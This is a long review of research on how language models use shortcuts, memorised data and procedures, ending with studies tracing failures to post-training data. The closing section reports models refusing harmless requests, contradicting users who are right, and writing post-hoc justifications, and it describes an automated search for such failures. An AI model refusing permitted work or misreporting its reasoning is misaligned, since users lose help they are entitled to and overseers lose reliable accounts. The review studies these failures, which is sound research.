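Thinking raised accuracy on the hard questions from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences, with a similar gain for implausible ones. The easy questions are more informative about shortcuts. On these, thinking cut the advantage of plausible content from 38 points to under three, so the model could follow the grammar when it could think first. On the medium questions, however, thinking opened a gap of 13 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model gained more from it on plausible sentences than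 on implausible ones. In one case, Gemini's written reasoning matched a bicycle with "cycled around" because that made sense, although the grammar required "orbited". In another, Gemini rejected the idea that a teacher had read a mailman his rights. Wording can also trigger other wrong assistant behaviour, such as an unneeded refusal.

The hard questions partly measure whether a model guesses the scoring convention. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the official answer to "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?" is "none", though a reader could reasonably say that the dog barked. Even with a single level of nesting, Claude without thinking correctly answered only 44.5% of the hard questions about plausible sentences, which suggests that nesting was not the only difficulty.

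The two sets of sentences also differ in ways other than plausibility. Madhusudan and colleagues generated them separately, so the words are not matched between sets, and the implausible set contains awkward verbs such as "neighed at" and "echolocated". They reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. This reply is fair for "pedaled", but an unusual verb can make a sentence harder to parse whatever the sentence means.

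They conclude from a pilot with 24 people that plausibility affects humans less consistently. But each condition used one sentence, with three people answering six questions each, so a single answer changed a condition's accuracy by more than five percentage points. Human accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% to 39% over the first three levels, then rose to 72% at the fourth. This pattern is more likely to reflect the choice of sentences than a human strategy.

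### Models that have the numbers but follow other cues

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it relies on a surface cue. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated these causes in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, which tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They asked each model questions such as which of two rivers is longer, then asked for the length of each river. They did the same for mountains, cities, chilli peppers and six other subjects. Comparing the two numbers a model gave produced the right answer considerably more often than asking the model directly.

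Three cues helped to predict the direct answers: which name came first, which was more popular, and which was closer in meaning to words like "longest". Popularity here means page views, and how often a name occurs in pretraining text can have effects of its own. Since popular rivers do tend to be longer, Lehmann and colleagues selected comparisons in which each cue was right half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers. They then computed a risk ratio for each cue:

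$$\text{RR} = \frac{\text{accuracy when the cue favours the right answer}}{\text{accuracy when the cue favours the wrong answer}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference. The ratio for name order reached almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, so the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in the position it tended to choose. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for closeness in meaning.

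A formula based only on these cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. Larger models followed their numbers more, especially when the two numbers were far enough apart that even a rough estimate would give the right order. This is close to what an ideal learner would do, since a cue is more useful when the direct evidence is unreliable. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models did better mainly because they used their knowledge more selectively. Two mid-sized models had more accurate numbers than some much larger ones but still made worse comparisons.

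The study somewhat overstates what the models knew, because its scoring program took the number closest to the truth when a reply contained several. The numbers the models gave also varied with the wording. Mount Davis is 979 metres high, but Qwen3-32B gave its height as 2,160 metres when asked directly and as about 1,482 metres while comparing it with another mountain.

Thinking raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by five to nine points and left the three cues with almost no effect on the two larger models. But in many cases the model seemed to choose a mountain or river first and then produce numbers in its written reasoning to justify the choice.

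### Defining a concept and using it

An exam can test a student's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will define it wrongly and also write every haiku wrongly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this precise. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation $f$ that a person might have,

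$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A person who passes the keystone must therefore understand the concept. But a model might misunderstand the concept in ways no person would and still pass. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Russian story.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, mostly from 2024, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example that met given conditions, and equally often when asked to edit one. They misclassified about 27% of examples (published as a rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing). In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word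 that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it did not.

A model's ability to recite a definition is evidently a poor sign that it can apply it. It is uncertain whether people differ from models as much as the theory requires, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. They only judged that someone who understood the concepts would not make some of the models' mistakes. But many people can explain what iambic pentameter is and still write a line that doesn't scan. Under the formal definition, a single mistake makes $f$ differ from $f^*$, whether it comes from a misunderstanding or a lapse in execution.

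Another test measured consistency by having a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%. In a second test, models answered questions they had written and then graded their answers. But here o3-mini did worse, with wrong grades about 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. The two tests do not seem to measure the same kind of understanding.

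### Showing that a cue is the cause

Even when a model's errors line up with a cue, something else that accompanies the cue may be responsible. The usual remedy is a counterfactual edit, which removes the cue, leaves the right answer unchanged and measures the effect on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole procedure for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes possible cues as short programs, such as one that detects "not" or "never" in the second sentence.
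2. A statistical test keeps the cues that go with a particular label, and a repeat on separate examples removes flukes.
3. A check on the trained classifier keeps the cues that accompany the classifier's mistakes.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the cue. The program from the first step confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model confirms that the right answer is the same.
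5. The classifier processes both versions.

For example, take the sentences "The board approved the plan" and "The board did not approve the plan". The second contradicts the first, and still does if an edit replaces "did not approve" with "rejected". If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "contradiction" for text $x$, and $x'$ is the edited text, the effect of the edit is

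$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

A consistently negative result means that the classifier had relied on the negation, or on something else that the edit changed.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, after training them on natural language inference. Ten cues had strong statistical support, and the edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points on average, and removing shared words lowered the probability of "follows" by up to 15 points. Both models had the same training examples for the task, so the presence of a cue in the data did not determine whether a model used it.

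The cue with the strongest link to its label was not confirmed in either model. It pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The edits still lowered the probability by 7.4 points, about as much as for some confirmed cues. The cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm a real effect. Ravuru and Srivastava nevertheless cite it as proof that a strong correlation need not affect a model.

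In sentiment classifiers, by contrast, none of the 13 cues that could be tested had a significant effect when an edit removed the cue but preserved the sentiment, even though words such as "wonderful" are strongly linked to positive reviews. This is expected if such words help make a review positive and the classifier responds equally well to other ways of saying the same thing.

An edit can change more than its target. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the rewritten examples and found that the original answer was still correct for 94. When several cues occurred together, the edits removed them all, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of any one cue. The HANS test set provides independent support. BERT scored about 52% on it, barely better than guessing. Retraining BERT to discount the confirmed cues raised the score to 65%, though results varied considerably between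 runs.

### Problems with no published answer

Memorised answers cannot explain the strongest results of 2026, because the problems had not been solved before. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

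Scores on unfamiliar puzzles have also risen fast. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to two articles by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, so the puzzles are less novel than an open problem in mathematics, but a player cannot solve a new environment by recalling the solution to an old one.

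These successes are compatible with the errors on riddles and river lengths. A large network can contain both a stored answer and a procedure for working it out, and the input affects which one it uses. The models that compared rivers had usable figures for the lengths but often followed the order of the names. A network is most likely to use a stored answer when it is given a familiar riddle, and it has no stored answer to use on an open problem. Gradient starvation may help preserve the preference for stored answers on riddles, because the usual answer is nearly always right and so leaves little error for training to correct.

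The two kinds of result also use different measures of success. The riddle study scored every answer, and the models answered without thinking first. A mathematical problem needs only one correct proof, and a checker can discard the failures. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts would produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time. A system can therefore solve very hard problems and still be unreliable on a single quick question. Blind guessing would have far less than a 1% chance of proving a difficult theorem, so the discovery isn't just luck.

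### The dispute over reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this reasoning. Højer (2025) argues against it in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. Common definitions describe reasoning as logical and systematic thinking, but he describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the current text and returns probabilities for the next token. In his account, output that looks logical reproduces regularities in the training data, and nothing in the model's design guarantees consistency. He would call the process "inference", in the statistical sense of drawing a prediction from data.

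Højer also proposes a measure that states the first behavioural design exactly. Let $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$ be the model's probabilities after text $x$, and let $t(x)$ be a rewording that preserves the logic. The model is approximately invariant if

$$d\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\, \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

for every such rewording, where $d$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. He adds a second requirement, which a model that ignored the text would fail: when a statement follows from the text by a rule of logic, the model should give it a probability of at least $1 - \delta$.

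Højer correctly describes a language model as a Markov kernel, but this does not support his conclusion. Any computer with a finite memory is also a Markov process if its "state" includes everything in that memory, even when it is running a proof checker that follows logical rules exactly. His argument from training is stronger, since predicting text does not require a model to be consistent. But a model may still learn a logical procedure that its training does not require. The small networks in the grokking experiments learned to add, although they could have fitted their training data by memorising it. Post-training also rewards many current models for reaching right answers, which is a different goal from matching the statistics of text.

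The opposing view defines reasoning by what it does, so a model that writes out intermediate steps and uses them to solve new problems is reasoning, even if it learned to do so by imitating human text. The weakness of this view is that writing out steps may improve a model's performance even when the model doesn't use what the steps say. Lehmann and colleagues found reasoning that looked like justification after the fact, and Højer cites an experiment in which even invalid steps improved performance on some tasks. He also cites a proof that writing intermediate steps lets a transformer compute things it otherwise could not, so the steps can contribute to the answer. Researchers can test whether a model relies on its steps in a particular case by altering a step and checking whether the conclusion changes accordingly.

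Much of the disagreement is about which word to use, and both sides could accept the same evidence about when a model's answers stay consistent. That evidence doesn't show how the model reaches its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro might have solved the altered riddles with a general procedure that checks the facts of each problem, or because it was trained on other altered riddles, which people have posted online for years to trick chatbots. New kinds of altered problem would help to separate these explanations, but a model could also solve them with a larger collection of heuristics.

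## Studies that compare model output with pretraining text

Nobody outside Google can check whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was trained on altered riddles, because Google, like most developers, keeps its training data private. A few groups have released both a model and its training text. The Pythia models, for example, were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Researchers can search these models' training text and compare it with their output.

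### Three measures of memorisation

The most direct measure is verbatim completion. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) split a 50-token passage in half. The model is given the first half and generates the most probable next token at each step. It completes the passage if its output matches the second half exactly.

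Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, instead measured how much a model's predictions on a document $x$ depend on having trained on it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{accuracy on } x \text{ of models trained with it} - \text{accuracy on } x \text{ of models trained without it}.$$

Accuracy here is the share of tokens a model predicts correctly, given the true text before each one. Both terms are averages over many models. The researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not.

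A third measure counts bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)},$$

or zero if the reference gives $x$ the higher probability. If the reference gives a passage a probability of $2^{-200}$ and the model gives it $2^{-150}$, the model has memorised 50 bits of it. A model that correctly answers "What is $2^{100}$?" may have memorised nothing by this measure, since a reference model that can multiply would give the same answer.

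The measures give different results for a software licence that appears on thousands of web pages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that OLMo-2-1B completes many such licences word for word, so they count as memorised on the first measure. But they score close to zero on the counterfactual measure, because models trained without one copy are still trained on the others. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found the same with a stock-market template that differed only in company names and figures. It scored 0.04, compared with 0.65 for an odd news item in capital letters. The licence would also score close to zero in bits if the reference model had learned it.

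A document can also have a high counterfactual score when the model is unlikely to reproduce a long stretch of it. If training on the document raises the model's accuracy on its tokens from 40% to 70%, the score is 0.3. But if the model has a 70% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, its chance of getting 25 in a row is only about 1 in 7,500.

A model's ability to complete a passage is also weak evidence that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues collected passages that a model completed, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-duplicates in the remaining data, some shared shorter stretches with other texts, and some followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When a broader filter also removed partial matches, the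 figure fell to about 1%. An exact-string search can therefore miss a near-duplicate that the model is reproducing.

### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured the total capacity of small models by training them on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. As the researchers added strings, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a million weights could hold the equivalent of about 5,100 strings.

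The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight. Both numbers are lower bounds, since a better-trained model might have stored more.

Even at the higher figure, a model with 8 billion weights could hold only about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, as some models of this size have, that is about 0.002 bits per token. It could still store some passages in full, but only a tiny fraction of its training text. This calculation assumes that a figure measured on models with at most 20 million weights also holds for much larger ones.

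When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, performance on new text began to improve once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model with no room left for individual examples has to store what the examples share. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove that lack of space is the cause. If it is, Gwern's catapulting proposal is less likely to work, because its large network would never run out of room for its small dataset, and the high learning rates alone would have to prevent memorisation.

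When the training text was large enough and contained no duplicates, the small models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. The remaining completions therefore came from general knowledge of the language.

### Number frequency and arithmetic

If a model has learned to multiply, its accuracy should not depend much on how often the numbers appear in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They used GPT-J-6B, an early open model trained on the Pile, and ranked numbers by how often they occur in that dataset. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most common tenth than when it was in the least common tenth. For addition, overall accuracy was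 88% and the gap was 17 points.

Common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easy by any method, so a number's frequency partly reflects how easy it is to multiply. But GPT-J-6B was over 20 percentage points more accurate with 24 than with 23, although the two are almost the same size. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in its training data, the Pile, so the difference was not simply due to a lack of exposure. The results suggest that the model relies on a mix of memorised products and heuristics, although a general procedure that handles rare numbers less reliably could also produce a difference in accuracy.

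Newer models make so few errors in simple sums that this effect can hardly appear there. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that two Llama 3 models answered every addition and subtraction problem in its test correctly, and that OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 scored at least 98.5%. The test did not cover multiplication or compare common numbers with rare ones, so it does not show whether the larger gap has closed.

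### Rare facts

The effect is more persistent for facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on questions with 10,000.

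Questions about rare facts might be harder, so the researchers looked at human accuracy on one of the question sets. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the pretraining text. However, they could read the relevant text while answering, so this shows that the questions were easy to understand, but not that the facts were easy to remember. A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a new model with 4.8 billion weights. It did much worse on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, so those documents had contributed to the right answers.

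*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in current models. The researchers asked 38 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then scored the references for accuracy and relevance. Most of the training data were private, so they used the number of published works on a topic to estimate how often it appears in the data. Reference quality rose with the number of published works in 37 of the 38 models.

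For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19),$$

where $P$ is the number of weights in billions, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A tenfold increase in $P$ adds 1.48 to the sum. To get the same gain from $S$, a topic would need about 1,600 times as many works.

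DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest overall score, and its scores across all 24 topics had almost no correlation with the number of works on each topic. But it scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Difficulty also confounds this comparison, because naming ten relevant works is much harder when only 32 exist, even for someone who has read them all.

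*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia-12B answered questions about a person or thing more accurately when that person or thing was common in its training text, and also when the particular name used in the question was common there. A fact may therefore be partly tied to the wording in which the model learned it.

Models can get some rare facts right with little memorising. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that OLMo-7B matched stars to constellations with 84% accuracy, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining data. Many star names contain a form of the constellation's name, as in Alpha Centauri, so the model may have learned a rule that works even for stars it rarely encountered.

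### Why low error requires memorisation

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that, for facts that follow no rule, a learner must memorise rare examples to get close to the lowest possible error. His argument starts from the long tail of natural data, in which many kinds of example are individually rare but common in total. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as having such a long tail.

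Suppose each of 100,000 unrelated facts has a one-in-a-million chance of being the subject of any passage or question. Together they account for 10% of questions. In a million training passages, about 37% of these facts will appear exactly once. A learner that ignores anything it has seen only once will get questions about those facts wrong, which adds 3.7 percentage points to its error rate.

The learner cannot distinguish useful facts that appear only once in its data from typing errors that will never recur. Storing a typing error does little harm to accuracy because nobody is likely to ask about it, but ignoring a fact causes a mistake every time someone asks about it. The learner is therefore most accurate if it stores both, although some of what it memorises will be useless.

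An ideal learner also stores facts that no short program can generate, but Feldman's argument does not depend on a preference for short programs. It does assume that nothing else in the data reveals the answer. That assumption fails for a sum that appears once in training if the learner can work out the rule for addition. The argument is also weaker for a model that can look things up. Kandpal and colleagues found that models relied less on how often a fact had appeared in training when they had access to retrieved documents.

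### Co-occurrence and factual association

A stored fact can still be of little use if the model has only learned which words appear together. For *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented countries, cities and facts about them, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They fine-tuned models on one of two kinds of text:

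- The "Narrative" text stated each fact directly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton."
- The "Referencing" text never stated the fact. A passage might give Copperton and two other cities a colour each, then mention that Andoria's capital is green. Copperton appeared with Andoria no more often than the other two cities did, so word counts could not identify the capital.

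To find out what the models had learned, the researchers compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" with its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on Narrative text, the two probabilities were almost identical. When trained on Referencing text, the same model gave "Copperton" a much higher probability after "is" than after "is not".

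Both kinds of text produced perfect scores on simple questions, but the results diverged on questions that used the facts in other ways:

| Question type (Llama 3 8B) | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed: which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Two-step: which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

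The researchers then restored the original weights a few layers at a time to find where the new knowledge was stored. After Narrative training, simple answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After Referencing training, both depended on the lowest third. The researchers conclude that the middle layers hold co-occurrence statistics and the lower layers hold factual associations.

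They used this to improve learning from Narrative text. After one round of training, they reset the upper two thirds of the layers and trained again, which raised two-step accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lowest third from the start barely helped, and the researchers think this is because the co-occurrence statistics were then stored there instead. If so, training usually stores these statistics in certain layers but can store them elsewhere.

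Besides removing co-occurrence, referencing text gives the model practice in using a new fact as one step of a longer task, which the two-step questions test. To predict the colour of Andoria's capital, for example, the model has to recall the city and then find its colour in the passage. This practice might explain much of the gain, even if removing co-occurrence also helps. A control text that required the same two steps but kept the co-occurrence would help to separate the two explanations.

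### The reversal curse

The reversed questions relate to a failure that Berglund and others named the "reversal curse" in 2023. They trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could name the film when given the director, but not the reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names is not always a fair test. "A dog is a mammal" does not imply "A mammal is a dog", so the question must use the correct inverse relation.

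The failure seems to come from word order in the training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models had learned how inverse relations work but still failed to reverse particular facts. The failure almost disappeared when the training data contained both orders. A model can evidently learn that "directed" and "was directed by" are inverses and still be able to retrieve a fact in only one direction.

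Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested a different remedy in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They hid words in the training sentences and had models fill them in, so that a model sometimes had to predict the director from the film. On the invented celebrities, accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 45% for Gemma-3 4B and reached 86% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

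Even after the remedy, the model seems to have stored a fact and its reverse separately. Their activations remained far apart, and in Gemma, a linear probe could not tell whether a step from a fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. However, a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a billion-weight model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. They see this as a step towards learning higher-level rules. But the results from Coda-Forno and colleagues show that accuracy alone cannot establish that a model has learned such rules, because it could give the same answers by storing two entries, one for each direction.

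### Documents that show a procedure

Reasoning appears to draw on pretraining text differently from factual recall. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer appear in the same document in the Pile. It then tested whether these counts predicted the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the answers. The link was strongest for trivia questions, the only task where it grew with model size, and was not significant for translation.

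Wang and colleagues call a weak link between a model's output and its pretraining text "generalisation", but a model that makes original mistakes would also produce a weak link. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the school maths problems in the study, so the maths results provide little evidence about successful reasoning.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by choosing types of maths problem that their models got right at least 80% of the time. For *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The exact method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare its answers, which is far too expensive. An influence function approximates the result:

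$$\text{influence of } x = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x).$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss on document $x$, and its gradient gives the direction in which training on the document moves the weights. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the weights move in each direction. The function $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, so the product estimates how much emphasizing the document more in training would raise or lower that log-probability. As a check, the researchers removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

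The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For maths problems the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though answers to many of the intermediate steps were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for maths problems often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, documents with the formula or code for it ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

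Ruis and colleagues found that documents that influenced the solution to one slope question also tended to influence the solutions to others, whatever the numbers. A reusable procedure would produce this pattern, but shared wording could too. The solutions use mostly the same words, so a document that makes the phrase "the slope is" more likely would raise the probability of every solution, even if the model had memorised the arithmetic. The researchers found little correlation among control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, which counts against shared wording as the explanation. They acknowledge that formatting accounts for some of the effect.

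Their sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, so it could easily have missed a few rare documents that contained the answers. The researchers think it unlikely that the models relied on such documents for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports this view. In the larger model, influence was somewhat more concentrated in the top-ranked documents for maths than for facts. This fits less well with the idea that reasoning draws on many documents, though the researchers warn that it may be noise.

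*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that an influential document is not necessarily a good one to train on next. Researchers can test the value of procedures more directly by controlling the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, which differed by algorithm.

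In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how models combine procedures with stored facts. Their training data presented every fact on its own but only some facts in worked chains of reasoning, and they tested whether a model could use the remaining facts in a chain. For a simplified transformer, they proved that the best weight to give isolated facts rises as the chains get longer and falls as more facts are missing from the chains. They found the same trends in a fuller transformer layer. Whether a model can reason with a fact it has only seen in isolation therefore depends partly on the balance between facts and worked examples in the rest of its training.

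## Studies that trace behaviour to post-training data

Post-training data contains far less text than pretraining data, and developers assemble it from separate sets of examples, each meant to teach one behaviour. One set might pair coding requests with working programs, another dangerous requests with refusals, and a third false claims with corrections. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate these replies. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

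Each set also has its own typical format, length and vocabulary, which can predict the behaviour just as well as the intended feature does. If the coding requests happen to use formal language, formal language can become a cue for writing code. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) names such failures after the separate "chunks" of data that produce them. In the usual studies of shortcuts, every example has a definite right answer, whereas post-training examples show where a behaviour should occur but rarely where it should not. A set that contains only false claims and corrections fits both the rule "correct false claims" and the rule "correct anything phrased like this".

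### A model that rejects true sums

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, answered the question "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The reply gives the right sum, so poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain the error. Murray and colleagues tested a grid of small sums and found that Haiku rejected most of them, except when the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected many, in a patchier pattern.

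They then asked Haiku about 2+5=7 in about 60 wordings, 20 times each. It always answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". They found no clear rule of syntax or formatting that separated the two groups. For a few wordings, such as "Is 2+5≠7?", "no" is the right answer. Training against false claims is a plausible cause, but they did not trace Haiku's behaviour to its training data.

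In the altered-riddle tests, models looked for a trick in a problem that no longer had one. Another failure is the reverse of this. A user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that his friend was crying. The model called this an amusing riddle and explained that the son was a donkey.

### Searching for failures

Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), which needs only a model's replies. It works as follows:

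1. A language model describes the prompts in an existing dataset with short attributes, such as "The query is in Russian".
2. The researchers write a rubric for one kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
3. The program draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. This happens about 360 times per round.
4. The model under test answers each prompt. A judge, which is another language model, scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. Scores above 70 indicate a clear failure.
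5. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and uses them to reweight the attributes for the next round.

If $s_j$ is the score of a kept prompt $j$, the new weight of attribute $a$ is

$$w(a) = \sum_{j \text{ has attribute } a} s_j.$$

An attribute that appears in two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80 has a weight of 170. An attribute that appears in only one, with a score of 60, has a weight of 60, so the program draws the first nearly three times as often. The scores usually stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds. Because each search settles on particular kinds of prompt, the researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel.

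They searched for five failures in seven models. The table gives the share of the 75 final prompts that produced a violation:

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a user who is right | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Unneeded code | Irrelevant maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
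| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

These rates describe prompts that the search selected because they caused failures, so they do not indicate how often users will encounter a failure. At typical settings, a search tries between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts and keeps 75. All 75 could be failures even if the model handled more than 99% of the prompts correctly.

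A low rate is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 scored 0% for unneeded code, but in one of the study's examples it answered a list of suggestions for sunny, rainy and snowy days with a Python program. Comparisons between models are problematic too, because the attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts, which may have made that model's failures easier to find, and because the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was one of the models tested.

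### Do the failures recur?

A search this large could find prompts on which the model failed only once, by chance. To test for this, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 replies to every version. Except in the searches for irrelevant maths, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. So most of these failures are stable responses to a kind of prompt, though the test cannot measure how common that kind of prompt is.

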